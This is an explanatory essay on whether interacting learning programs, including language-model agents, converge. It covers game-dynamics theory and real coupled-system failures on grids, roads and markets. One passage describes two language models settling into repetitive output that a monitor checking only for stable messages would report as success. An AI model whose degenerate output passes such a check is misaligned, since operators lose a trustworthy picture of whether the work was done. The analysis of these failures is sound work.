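In the most useful test, an operator would use the plant's decay rate to set a limit on how fast agents can change, then enforce it on a working system for several months. The operator would record how often agents tried to exceed the limit and how much the delays reduced performance. If agents rarely reached the limit, the classical proof would cover them with little loss of performance. If they reached it constantly, their owners would have to add damping to the plant or accept either slower adaptation or a weaker guarantee.

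## Whether systems that learn from one another settle at all

A Lyapunov function can prove convergence only if the system converges. Until now the difficulty has mostly been finding a certificate or keeping it valid. When programs learn from one another, the system may have no equilibrium, or may have one and never reach it. A better solver or tighter bound cannot produce a proof in either case, so whether the system settles is a more basic question than how to certify that it does.

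### Two learners with opposed goals

Suppose the network operator's program sets an evening discount y on electricity, where a negative y is a surcharge. The charging company's program decides how much charging x to move into the evening, where a negative x moves charging out of it. The company saves xy and the operator loses the same amount. Each program changes its own number in the direction that improves its own result, at a rate equal to the slope of its payoff:

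x′ = y
y′ = −x

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If V = x² + y², then V changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the two programs circle the equilibrium forever at their original distance from it. A discount increases charging, the operator responds to heavy charging by replacing the discount with a surcharge, the surcharge reduces charging, and the operator brings the discount back.

Real programs learn in steps. If both take steps of 0.1 at the same time, x becomes x + 0.1y and y becomes y − 0.1x, which multiplies V by exactly 1.01. The distance from equilibrium then doubles in about 140 steps, or a little over two circuits. Halving the step size only slows the growth, and the distance then doubles in about 555 steps.

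The function that would normally prove stability diagnoses the failure here. It stays constant in continuous time and rises when the programs learn in steps. It also suggests a remedy, which is to add something that makes V fall. Suppose the company pays a penalty of cx²/2 for large shifts and the operator pays cy²/2 for large discounts or surcharges. The equations become

x′ = y − cx
y′ = −x − cy

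and V′ = −2cV. With steps of 0.1 and c = 0.1, each step multiplies V by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the distance now halves about every 140 steps. A penalty below about 0.05 is too weak to offset the growth caused by the steps.

If the designer does not know where the equilibrium is, the penalty can make the programs settle in the wrong place. If the equilibrium were at x = y = 1 and the penalty still pulled towards zero, they would settle about 0.14 away from it. The extra-gradient method avoids this by looking ahead. Both programs calculate where one ordinary step would take them, then use the slopes at that point for the real step. This also multiplies V by 0.9901, and it leaves the equilibrium where it was. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists the method among several algorithms that provably converge in zero-sum games, where one side's gain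 is the other's loss. But both owners have to adopt it, because if only the company's program looks ahead, the pair goes back to circling without end.

### Cycles and chaos

The circling also occurs with other payoffs. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study a large family of learning rules called Follow the Regularized Leader. A program using one of these rules adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals. A penalty on extreme strategies, called a regulariser, keeps the program from committing entirely to one action.

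Their main theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games in continuous time. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. If the game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use every action with positive probability, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The players may use different regularisers. The result also holds for networks of players who compete in pairs, provided that each pair's payoffs add up to a constant and the network has an equilibrium of the same kind.

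A penalty stabilised the two programs above, but regularised learners cycle because their regulariser acts differently. The penalty reduced the payoff at every moment, so it damped the motion continuously. A regularised learner instead weighs the regulariser once against a running total of past payoffs, which affects how it turns totals into probabilities but adds no damping.

The game of matching pennies shows how learners can fail to converge. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Let p and q be their probabilities of showing heads. Under the most common learning rule in the family, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. It equals 0.0625 at the equilibrium, p = q = 0.5, so a pair that starts at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, where the product is 0.04, can never reach it. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a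 Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that such learners follow the same kind of equations as mechanical systems without friction, whatever the size or structure of the network.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the learners gradually abandon the actions that equilibria never use and circle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one action in it.

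Slightly larger games can be less regular. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found that learning can be chaotic in rock–paper–scissors, which has only three actions per player. In the zero-sum version, learning may follow a simple or an extremely complicated path, depending on where the players start. When the payoffs did not sum to zero, they found stretches of chaotic behaviour that eventually ended.

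Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer studied learning in games without any special structure. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), two players with 50 possible moves each learn by reinforcement, with a parameter that controls how quickly they forget. Their strategies move in a space of 98 dimensions. For some parameters the strategies ended in a repeating cycle, and for others in chaos. In the most complicated case, a player would use a move heavily for a short time and then almost never, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷². *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018), which they wrote with James Sanders, reports that the range of parameters for which learning converges shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

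These two studies use random payoffs, much as May used random couplings, so the same caution applies. Companies on a grid share a frequency and a price, so their payoffs are far from random. The results are good evidence against assuming by default that many learners will converge, but they are weak evidence about any particular market.

### No rule works for every game

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled learning rule always converges to a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the other players' payoffs. This describes the four companies on the grid, which can observe one another's behaviour but not the payoffs behind it.

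One example is a game with three players, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 0.5.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. The equilibrium moves to a point where player 1 uses probability 0.51, say, and the others still use 0.5.
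2. Player 1 cannot see this change, so its rule has to be the same in both games. To rest at both equilibria, it must stand still at 0.51 as well as at 0.5 when the others are at 0.5.
3. The same holds for every nearby value, so player 1 never corrects its own deviation. Neither do the others.
4. In the linearised equations, every number on the diagonal of the matrix is therefore zero. The eigenvalues add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

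The theorem covers smooth differential equations that must work for every game close to the example, and it counts a rule as convergent only if all those eigenvalues have negative real parts. A rule may still converge in one particular game. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use randomness or memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that random experiments plus a memory of the last two periods are enough to reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if one exists. But the search may be very long, since ten companies with ten settings each have ten billion combinations. Every experiment on a live grid also affects customers.

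A later theorem drops the restriction on information. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers any continuous, deterministic rule that rests at every Nash equilibrium, even one that uses all the payoffs. Convergence here means that the rule has a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere except at equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. The paper presents a game with three actions per player in which no such rule converges.

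The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. If a suitable V existed, the rule would continuously move the whole space of strategies into a thin ring around that loop. Topology rules this out because the ring has a hole and the space of strategies doesn't. In the 2022 version, Milionis and colleagues calculate that the same argument covers approximate equilibria with an error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. The argument then also applies to a range of games close to this one, provided the rule must rest at every approximate equilibrium.

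The exact theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It relies on a degenerate game, one whose equilibria form a continuum because of coincidences among the payoffs, and almost all games are nondegenerate. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that convergent rules exist for every nondegenerate game. The simplest is to pick an equilibrium y and move straight towards it, with the distance to y as the Lyapunov function. This rule is useless as a model of learning because it requires knowing y in advance.

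Biggar and colleagues therefore look for the obstacle in computation rather than topology. They prove that no rule can have both easily computed steps and an easily computed Lyapunov function for every game, unless two classes of problems, PPAD and CLS, are the same. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD. CLS contains problems that a computer can solve by following an easily computed function downhill. Most computer scientists expect the classes to differ. Biggar and colleagues also conjecture that no easily computed rule converges in every game, even if the requirement for an easily computed Lyapunov function is dropped, but they give reasons to think that the usual kinds of proof will fail.

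These results leave an engineer some reassurance because they concern rules that must work in every game, while an operator has one market and may know a lot about it. They also concern reaching a Nash equilibrium, which is different from settling. If the programs settle somewhere else, at least one of them could do better by changing its strategy, but the grid may still run well.

Charles Conley's theorem from the 1970s shows that any continuous system on a bounded space tends toward what he called the chain recurrent set, which contains the states to which the system can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Every such system has a function that keeps decreasing while the system is outside this set. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes the set as the natural prediction for learners that do not reach the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function in this wider sense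 therefore always exists, but it may give an operator no information. For the two circling programs, every state is chain recurrent, so the function is constant.

### Games that behave like one optimisation

In some families of games, at least one uncoupled rule does converge. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding inferior actions. Not every uncoupled rule converges in these families, as the circling programs show.

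A potential game has a single function Φ that records everyone's incentives. If one player changes its action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Suppose two generating companies choose outputs x₁ and x₂, the price after costs is 3 − x₁ − x₂, and each earns its output times that price. Then

Φ = 3(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂

has the right slopes for both. If each company follows the slope of its own profit, Φ rises until both slopes are zero, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where Φ = 3. The gap V = 3 − Φ is therefore a Lyapunov function. For two smooth payoffs, a potential exists when a change in x₂ alters the first player's slope exactly as much as a change in x₁ alters the second's. Here both effects are −1. In the game with payoff xy they are +1 and −1, which is why it circles.

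Economists call this quantity-setting contest a Cournot game. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, study language-model agents playing one and note that such agents are beginning to manage generators, batteries and large buildings in electricity markets.

Even with a potential, learners that all move at once may not settle. With n companies and a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the deviation in total output by 1 − 0.1(n + 1). With 18 companies this factor is −0.9, so the total overshoots every round but eventually settles. With 20 it is −1.1, and the oscillation grows. If the companies take turns, V falls at every step that changes anything, however many companies there are. If the potential has several peaks, where the companies settle can depend on where they start.

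### Models that change the data they learn from

A single learner can fail to settle if its predictions change what it is trying to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, which changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

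Let θ be a forecast of the evening load. Drivers see it and avoid busy periods, so the load that follows is 10 − εθ. Retraining sets the next forecast to the load just observed:

θₜ₊₁ = 10 − εθₜ

With ε = 0.5 and a first forecast of 10, the next three forecasts are 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and later ones approach 6.67. With ε = 1.2, each error is 20% larger than the last and has the opposite sign.

The general theorem by Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss function, which measures prediction errors, has curvature of at least γ in the model's parameters, and its slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the data or the parameters. If

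ε < γ/β

repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round shrinks the distance to it by a factor of at most εβ/γ. For squared error β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the example.

Each assumption is necessary for the guarantee. If the loss is a straight line, the model can jump between two extremes forever, however small ε is. If the data change abruptly in response to the model, a stable model may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is below, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. A traffic forecast could alternate like this if every driver avoided a road as soon as a program predicted congestion.

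Neural networks usually violate the curvature assumption because their loss has many local minima. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this assumption about the network's weights with one about its predictions, but needs a stricter assumption about how the data change in response to the model. A stable model may not be the best one, since a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best model are close if the data respond only weakly to the model.

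The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which fails when other systems are learning too. Suppose several companies forecast the same evening load, and drivers react to all the forecasts, so that the load is 10 minus 0.3 times their sum. If one company tests its forecast while the others keep theirs fixed, it measures a sensitivity of 0.3, well below 1. But if all of them retrain together, the sensitivity is 0.9 with three companies and 1.2 with four, so adding the fourth makes the forecasts unstable even though every company has passed its own test.

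Taking turns helps here too. If each company waits to update until the data reflect the previous company's new forecast, the forecasts converge for any number of companies. Taking turns would not help four companies whose forecasts, like the bank's, reinforced themselves with the same strength. In 2022 Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu proved that several learners predicting the same outcome can converge, become unstable or behave chaotically, depending on how cautiously they update.

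### What an operator can know without an equilibrium

Several kinds of analysis work even if a grid of learners has no fixed equilibrium, but they promise different things.

Contraction analysis compares two trajectories of the same system rather than one trajectory with a resting point. A system contracts if the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at a guaranteed rate. The theorem on retraining is a contraction result. A system of differential equations contracts if its matrix of partial derivatives, averaged with its transpose, has only eigenvalues of at most −c at all states and times, for some positive c. The distance then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed this approach for control engineering in the 1990s.

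For the two programs with a penalty, the matrix has −c on the diagonal and +1 and −1 elsewhere. Averaging the matrix with its transpose cancels the +1 and −1, so the pair contracts at rate c. This holds even if the best discount and the best amount of charging drift through the day, because drift in the payoffs affects any two trajectories equally. After a fault, the programs therefore return toward the path they would otherwise have followed. With c = 0.1, a displacement of 1 falls to about 0.05 after 30 units of time. If the model is right, an operator can also simulate a day from one starting point to find the path that the programs will approach from any other. That path may still be unacceptable, and proving contraction requires bounds on how all the companies' programs respond to one another.

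A bounded invariant set, such as the one a safety filter maintains, gives a weaker guarantee than convergence but requires less knowledge of the learners. The two programs without a penalty could cycle inside the set forever, so the operator can size equipment for the extremes but has to tolerate constant movement.

Lyapunov exponents, which are different from Lyapunov functions, measure how sensitive a system is to small differences in its starting state. The largest exponent λ is the average rate at which two very close trajectories separate, so a tiny gap between them changes roughly as e^(λt). If λ is negative, nearby trajectories converge. If it is positive and the system stays bounded, the system is usually chaotic. An operator can use the exponent to judge how far ahead a forecast is worth making, but it is normally estimated from data or simulation, so it doesn't guarantee how the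 system will behave.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a loop that feeds a small Qwen model's output back into it. The loop returns the model's probabilities for the next word, instead of one chosen word, and adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity. In one run of 2,000 steps, the most probable text repeated the same seven tokens (words or fragments of words) throughout. The Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so small differences in the underlying state doubled about every eight steps. At that rate, an error of one millionth would grow to a tenth in about 127 steps. An observer who read only the text would have concluded that the system had settled into a cycle.

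Ordinary language models choose discrete tokens, which makes the Lyapunov exponent hard to measure. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares pairs of slightly different runs. While both runs choose the same tokens, their internal states move closer together, which gives a negative exponent. When one token differs, the states jump apart. The paper presents these jumps as qualitative evidence of sensitivity, but reports that they prevent a robust estimate of the exponent.

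In learning theory, a program's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned on average, in hindsight, than the program did. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time their learners' regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponents do. With two actions and the most common regulariser, the constant is ln 2, so regret is below 0.007 after 100 units of time. The learners in matching pennies meet this bound while their strategies circle.

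Low regret therefore gives a guarantee to the owner of a program but not to the operator of the grid. The circling programs' x and y each average exactly zero over a circuit, which is the equilibrium value, but a transformer has to carry the peaks. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a similar pattern in the El Farol Bar problem, where people want to go to a bar only if fewer than, say, 60% of the others do. In simulations, attendance was statistically stable at best, since its mean approached 60% but the size of the fluctuations around it depended heavily on the parameters.

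### Experiments with language-model agents

Nobody has written down the learning rule of language-model agents, so whether they converge has to be tested by experiment. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of cycling. Pairs of agents based on the Qwen or Granite models played four simple games for ten rounds. When the agents could not exchange messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents changed their action after every round. An agent with a 50% chance of changing its action after each round would do this in about one game in 500.

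The alternation must come from how the models respond to the history of play or to the prompt, because it also occurs when the players' interests do not conflict. In Harmony, one of the games, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does, so a program that picked its best action would settle immediately. Yet both agents alternated in every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs and 498 of 600 Granite pairs. As the paper's title indicates, play was steadier when the agents could send each other non-binding messages.

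For a grid, it also matters whether the agents alternate in step, because their swings cancel only when they move in opposite directions. Among the Qwen pairs that alternated perfectly, 73% were in step in Harmony and 88% in a second game, Snowdrift. This resembles the earlier worry about companies that buy the same software, although ten rounds are too few to show that the pattern lasts.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that agents come close to a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game if they infer their opponents' strategies from past play and choose good long-term responses to them. Agents that predict only the next move can still reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but should generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. The study then tests agents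 against copies of themselves in five repeated games. The theorem applies only to agents that reason as it assumes, and the alternating agents in Harmony clearly did not. An operator would have to test the particular model and prompt before relying on the theorem.

The prompt alone can determine whether a system settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a single model repeatedly received its own output with one of two instructions. Under one instruction the text stabilised within 20 to 30 rounds, and under the other it showed no sign of convergence in 50. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions could therefore stop a system from converging without changing the model.

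Systems that learn from one another may also settle into useless behavior. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two older models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, respond to each other for many turns without outside input. Most conversations began coherently but later became repetitive, often repeating one short phrase. If two agents assigned to balance a power grid did the same, a monitor that checked only whether their messages had stopped changing would report success, even if the grid's frequency was still falling.

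## What failures in real coupled systems show

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems, simulations and small experiments. Roads, power grids, markets and fleets of driverless cars already combine automated parts that belong to different owners, and several of these systems have failed publicly. How each case bears on the dispute over Lyapunov analysis depends on whether the components were learning while they ran, whether anyone had a usable model of them, whether existing analysis predicted the behaviour, and whether the failure was one of stability at all.

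| Case | Learning while running? | Usable model? | Predicted by analysis? | Failure of stability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control in 2018 cars | No sign of it | Yes, fitted to road data | Yes, but the model underestimated it | Yes, of string stability |
| Nashville traffic trial, 2022 | No, training came first | Partly | Partly | No, the trial tried to cure one |
| Data centres leaving the grid, 2024–2026 | No | Not in the grid operators' hands | Not in 2024 | Mostly not, since the grid recovered |
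| Flash Crash, 2010 | None reported | Not of the whole market | No | Yes, briefly |
| Waymo cars in a power cut, 2025 | None reported | A queue model would have helped | No published analysis | Probably, of a queue |
| Language-model agents, 2026 | Partly, through memory | No | No | Partly, but mostly of security |

No investigator has traced any of these failures outside the laboratory to a controller that was learning at the time. More often, people lacked a model of someone else's equipment.

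### Cruise control that amplifies braking

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove a set pattern of speeds, and the test car followed it. The manufacturers' code was secret, so the researchers fitted a simple model to the recorded speeds:

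v′ = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(v_ahead − v)

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, η is the gap at rest and T is the target time gap. The parameters k₁ and k₂ describe how strongly the car reacts to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed between the two cars. A fifth parameter is the delay, of up to a second, in measuring the gap and the speed of the car ahead.

All seven models were string unstable, at both the shortest and the longest following distance. A short calculation shows how far they were from passing. Without the delay, the model is string stable exactly when

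k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

The published parameters give values between 0.30 and 0.89, and the delay makes the condition harder to meet. But each fitted model is asymptotically stable on its own.

Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last fell below 25 miles per hour, the speed at which its cruise control returns control to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 to 25 miles per hour, an average of about 23% per car. The fitted model predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 miles per hour. Black-box analysis of two-car tests therefore correctly predicted that the disturbance would grow, but underestimated how much. A car that narrowly passed such an analysis might still amplify disturbances on the road.

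The result covers two makes, and the cars in the long line were all one model, set to its closest following distance. The study did not compare cruise control with human drivers, so it doesn't show that cruise control makes traffic worse. Gunter and colleagues point out that people may amplify disturbances even more.

### A hundred cars against traffic waves

Human drivers do amplify disturbances in traffic. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reviews a ring-road experiment in which a stop-and-go wave formed among human-driven cars within about 90 seconds. One automated car then smoothed the wave, cutting fuel use by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. When a human took over that car again, the wave came back. This is good evidence that the controller caused the improvement, but the experiment did not include junctions or lane changes.

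The same researchers later tried the idea on a real motorway. In November 2022 they drove 100 partly automated cars among ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where cameras recorded every vehicle along four miles of road. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a central planner sent target speeds over the mobile network, and a controller on each car combined them with its own sensor readings. Some controllers were conventionally designed, and others were networks trained by reinforcement learning and frozen before the test.

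Several features of the trial make a proof difficult. The fleet included three car models, and only the Toyotas accepted direct commands for acceleration. On the Nissans and Cadillacs, the software could only change the cruise-control settings. Some of the planner's traffic data were also about three minutes old. A stop-and-go wave typically moves backwards at about 5 metres per second, so in three minutes it could travel about 900 metres, more than the length of a typical road segment in the data. The planner needed a separate program to correct for the delay.

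The team could also change controllers between tests, using results less than 24 hours old. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that combining modules just because their interfaces match can cause stability and convergence problems. They accepted this risk because nobody fully knew how traffic would respond until testing began. This was reasonable for an experiment with trained drivers on board, but a permanent service would need limits on such changes.

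The best-known estimate of the effect, in *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), is a 15–20% energy saving around the controlled cars, with smaller traffic waves. The estimate has no stated margin of error and covers only nearby traffic, not the whole motorway. Traffic also varies from day to day for reasons unrelated to the controllers. Suppose average fuel use per mile has a day-to-day standard deviation of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 5% across the motorway, researchers would need about 63 days with the controllers on and 63 with them off. Detecting a 15% saving would take about seven days of each. The trial lasted only one week in total, so its estimate is encouraging but weak evidence.

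Simple arithmetic also gives some reason for caution about small fleets. If each human driver amplifies a wave by a factor of 1.1, then 24 drivers in a row amplify it almost tenfold. To cancel this, an automated car behind them has to shrink the wave to about a tenth of its size, which requires a large gap in front that other drivers may move into. The motorway results suggest some smoothing is possible anyway, perhaps because real waves stop growing once traffic stops.

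*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) grew out of further field experiments in autumn 2025. It examines the emissions that smoothing could save, which is an upper limit on the benefit rather than a measurement of what a fleet achieved.

### Data centres that left the grid together

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load then disconnected from the grid, which the operators had not expected. The cause appears in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids.

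After a fault, automatic switches try to reconnect a line in case the problem was temporary. This line's switches tried three times at each end, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, and the line's protection cleared all of them correctly. But many of the data centres were set to move to backup power if they detected three voltage dips within a minute, and to stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand then dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

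These were fixed protection rules. Some of the servers may have been training or running AI models, but no AI model controlled the disconnection. An engineer could write the rule in a few lines and add the count of recent dips to the state variables of a grid model. The owners knew their settings, but the grid operators had no model that included them. If the switches had waited more than a minute before the third attempt, the count would not have reached three at that point. NERC now asks grid companies to consider this when they set the timing of these attempts.

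The grid remained stable. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and returned to 60 in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting voltage-support equipment. In terms of input-to-state stability, the rule created a larger disturbance than the planners had allowed for, but the grid could still absorb it. A statistical analysis of past data would probably have missed the danger too, because grids had not historically lost so much load at once after a fault.

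The same area lost about 1,500 megawatts again on 17 February 2025, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. On 22 July 2026 it lost about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of PJM's total load. This time a single line failure triggered the loss. About 2,970 megawatts disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the net loss.) PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes.

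The 2026 event is more worrying than the earlier ones because its second wave shows a feedback loop. Each megawatt lost in the first wave caused the loss of about 0.37 megawatts in the second. If every later wave had been 0.37 times the size of the one before, the losses would have reached about 4,700 megawatts before dying out. They stopped short of that, but planners cannot assume the ratio is constant. Protection devices act when voltage crosses a threshold, so a slightly larger first wave might trip many more of them and push the ratio above one. With those thresholds, a small-gain analysis could determine whether that would happen.

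NERC mainly recommends better information. It wants grid companies to require a dynamic model of every large load, showing how the load responds to a disturbance from moment to moment, and to study how much load a fault could remove. Its review also warns that one generic model of a data centre would not be enough, because responses vary with the equipment vendor and each owner's settings. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (March 2026) added that models of such events must include constant-power devices, which draw the same power whatever the voltage.

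These devices can cause real instability. When voltage falls, a constant-power load draws more current, which lowers the voltage further. In a simple circuit with a supply of 1 and a line resistance of 0.1, the voltage V at the load satisfies

V = 1 − 0.1P/V

where P is the power it draws. With P = 1, the voltage settles at about 0.89. With P = 2.5 it is 0.5, and above that the equation has no solution, so the circuit has no equilibrium to return to.

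AI training can also make electricity demand rise and fall sharply, because thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a consultancy's summary of a formal NERC alert, lists repeated ramping and rapid changes within a minute among the problems with large loads. Grid companies and other recipients had to respond to the alert in full by January 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (July 2026) concludes that the organisation "must act now" on large computational loads and describes AI data centres as hard to forecast and plan for. A swing in demand is a disturbance, not an instability, and a grid with enough damping can absorb it. But swings that repeat at one of the grid's natural frequencies can build up a much larger oscillation than a single change of the same size.

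On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable rules by the end of the year, but PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027. Such a rule would constrain the component from outside, much like a safety filter. However, the data centres' dip counter was also a protective device, and it worked as intended for its owners, keeping their servers running by passing the problem on to the grid. A filter that protects one owner can therefore be a hazard to everyone else on the grid.

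### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

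The loop is easy to model in outline. Let S be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, h the number of times that fast traders resell each of them in that minute, and B all other trading. The next minute's sales are

0.09 × (B + (1 + h)S)

so the gain around the loop is 0.09(1 + h). With h = 3 it is 0.36, and sales settle down. With h above about 10 it exceeds one, and sales grow from minute to minute. The program was harmless or dangerous depending on how other firms' programs behaved, which its owner could not see. Volume was not the whole explanation, because falling prices also drove buyers away. The regulators found that orders to buy the futures had dropped to less than 1% of their morning level.

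As futures prices fell, a simple automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, after which prices steadied and then rose. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing reasonably supports the case for confinement. The safeguard did not cover other markets, where many individual shares kept falling and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from where they had been moments earlier.

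The official account describes the selling program as a fixed rule and does not attribute the crash to learning. The high-frequency firms' programs were private, so they may have involved some learning. The cause also remained open to revision. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, although they had an unusually complete record of trades and orders.

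### Driverless cars waiting for an answer

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

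In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion.

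SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives a less favourable account. It reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. It also counts over 1,500 stalled cars, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand fits Waymo's figure of just under 4% of stops.

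Waymo has reported no learning during the event. The confirmation rule was a precaution from the company's early deployment, when its fleet was smaller. The failure looks like an overloaded queue, for which Foster's condition is the natural test. Let V be the number of unanswered requests, and suppose the remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, V falls on average whenever there is a backlog. If 50 arrive, V grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes. At that rate the fleet has no stable operating point, even though the four-way-stop rule may be safe at every junction.

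There may also have been a feedback loop. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed from images of the event that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested, as speculation, that poor handling of excess requests could make delays spiral, especially if the system treats each car as independent. Suppose that every ten waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. With 35 ordinary requests and a capacity of 40, the backlog q then changes at a rate of

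35 + 0.1q − 40 = 0.1q − 5

A backlog below 50 clears, but a larger one grows without limit, even though ordinary requests never exceed capacity. The queue's equilibrium has a small region of attraction, and a short burst of requests is enough to push the backlog outside it.

Nobody outside Waymo can check whether this happened. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, according to SFCTA. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars send fewer requests for help. Both changes make sense in the queue model because they act before the backlog becomes large.

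This case is the best support here for the statistical position. An analyst would have needed to predict only the average rate of requests during a citywide power cut, not any car's next move. However, records of ordinary days, when cars ask at different times, would have been a poor guide to that rate because a common cause triggered these requests.

### Agents that pass on bad habits

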